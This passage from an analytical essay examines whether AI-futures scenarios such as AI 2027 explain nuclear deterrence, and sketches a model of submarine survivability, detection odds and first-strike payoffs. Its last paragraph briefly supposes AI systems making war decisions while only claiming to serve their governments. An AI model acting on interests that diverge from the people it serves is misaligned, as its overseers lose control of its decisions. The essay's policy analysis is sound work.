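| **What the peace rests on** | A bargain between two AI systems | A treaty that becomes a near-monopoly | A treaty backed by mutual vulnerability | The author's choice of premise |

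### Whether the authors assume deterrence

As the table shows, it is partly unfair to say that these works take deterrence for granted, because most of the peace they describe comes from something else. Both endings of *AI 2027* replace rivalry with a single enforcing system. Plan A creates a new kind of deterrence and argues for it at length, as do *Superintelligence Strategy* with MAIM and Goldstein and Salib with nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner expects a leading power to overcome nuclear deterrence, but he at least names the drones and interceptors that would do it.

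The charge is fairer for the months before each bargain. In both endings of *AI 2027*, a nuclear-armed China learns that it may soon be helpless and does not fight. Nuclear weapons may explain why the United States does not attack it first, but *AI 2027* also describes technology that could remove that protection. The scenario needs China to be strong enough to deter an American attack but too weak, or too cautious, to launch its own. This combination is possible, but the scenario does not give the reasons for it.

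*AI 2027* defends its approach on the grounds that a scenario has a different purpose from a formal model. Its introduction says that claims about the future are often frustratingly vague, so the scenario is concrete and quantitative, even though this means depicting only one of many possible futures. It draws on trends, wargames and expert advice. It aims to predict accurately and does not recommend either ending. The Lawfare notice for an interview with Kokotajlo mentions "scenario scrutiny", his group's method of testing a policy by writing out how it would unfold so that others can find the step that fails.

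Month-by-month scenarios are useful because they prompt questions that few people would otherwise ask, such as how many chips must be replaced before a treaty enforces itself. But a single storyline doesn't show how much luck it depends on. If war is possible at five points in the story, with a 10 percent risk at each, the chance of avoiding it throughout is about 59 percent. A short note at each point could give the estimated risk and the reason for it.

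### What a minimal model would have to state

Even a simple model could support or undermine these stories, but it would have to specify four things for each pair of rivals.

The model needs the number of weapons that could survive a surprise attack, grouped by how an attacker would have to find them. For China, the groups might be submarines at sea, missile trucks on the road and silos that could launch on warning.

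**Detection odds.** For each kind of weapon, it needs the chance that one escapes being found, destroyed or intercepted. If n submarines are at sea and each has an independent chance e of surviving and getting a warhead through, the chance of devastating retaliation is

r = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

The model also needs the chance that one breakthrough exposes all the submarines together, since independence flatters the defender.

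**Lead times** are how fast e falls as the attacker's AI improves and how soon the victim can restore it. *International security*, a paper from OpenAI, imagines AI making undersea sensing progress ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, sensors would have made about a century's worth of progress at the old rate. A navy that began designing a new submarine in 2030 might be putting it to sea around 2040.

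The model's last inputs are the payoffs, which are what each side would gain by disarming the other, what it would lose to retaliation, and what it expects if it waits. The inequality in the first section combines these. With the invented peacetime numbers used there, attacking has a higher expected payoff than waiting when r is below 0.8 percent.

Suppose three submarines are at sea, each starts with an even chance of getting through, and the victim needs six years to put a countermeasure into service. The table shows how long the victim would be exposed.

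| Each year, e falls to | First year in which attack pays | Years exposed before the countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| a half of its value | 8 | none |
| a quarter | 4 | 2 |
| a tenth | 3 | 3 |
| a hundredth | 2 | 4 |

The race ending of *AI 2027* allows about a year between the arrival of superintelligence in 2028 and the deal in 2029. For an American attack to be worthwhile within that year, e would have to fall to about 1/190 of its starting value. The story is consistent with e falling that fast or more slowly. If it fell more slowly, China's submarines could explain why the United States did not attack, and the deal would look like an ordinary arms agreement between two powers that still feared each other. If it fell that fast, China could not have deterred an attack, and the peace needs another explanation.

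Payoffs matter just as much. In the crisis example from the first section, where a government already expects war, attacking is the better choice whenever r is below about 51 percent. Even in the slowest row of the table, r falls below that level in the second year. A scenario can therefore be right that nobody would attack without a prior crisis, yet understate the risk of an attack during a dispute over Taiwan.

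The model also has to include a third power, with its own forces and fears, because an American attack on China has to leave the United States enough weapons to deter Russia. If AI systems make the decisions, as they do in both endings of *AI 2027*, the model has to include what those systems would lose in a war, which may be far less than the governments they claim to serve would.
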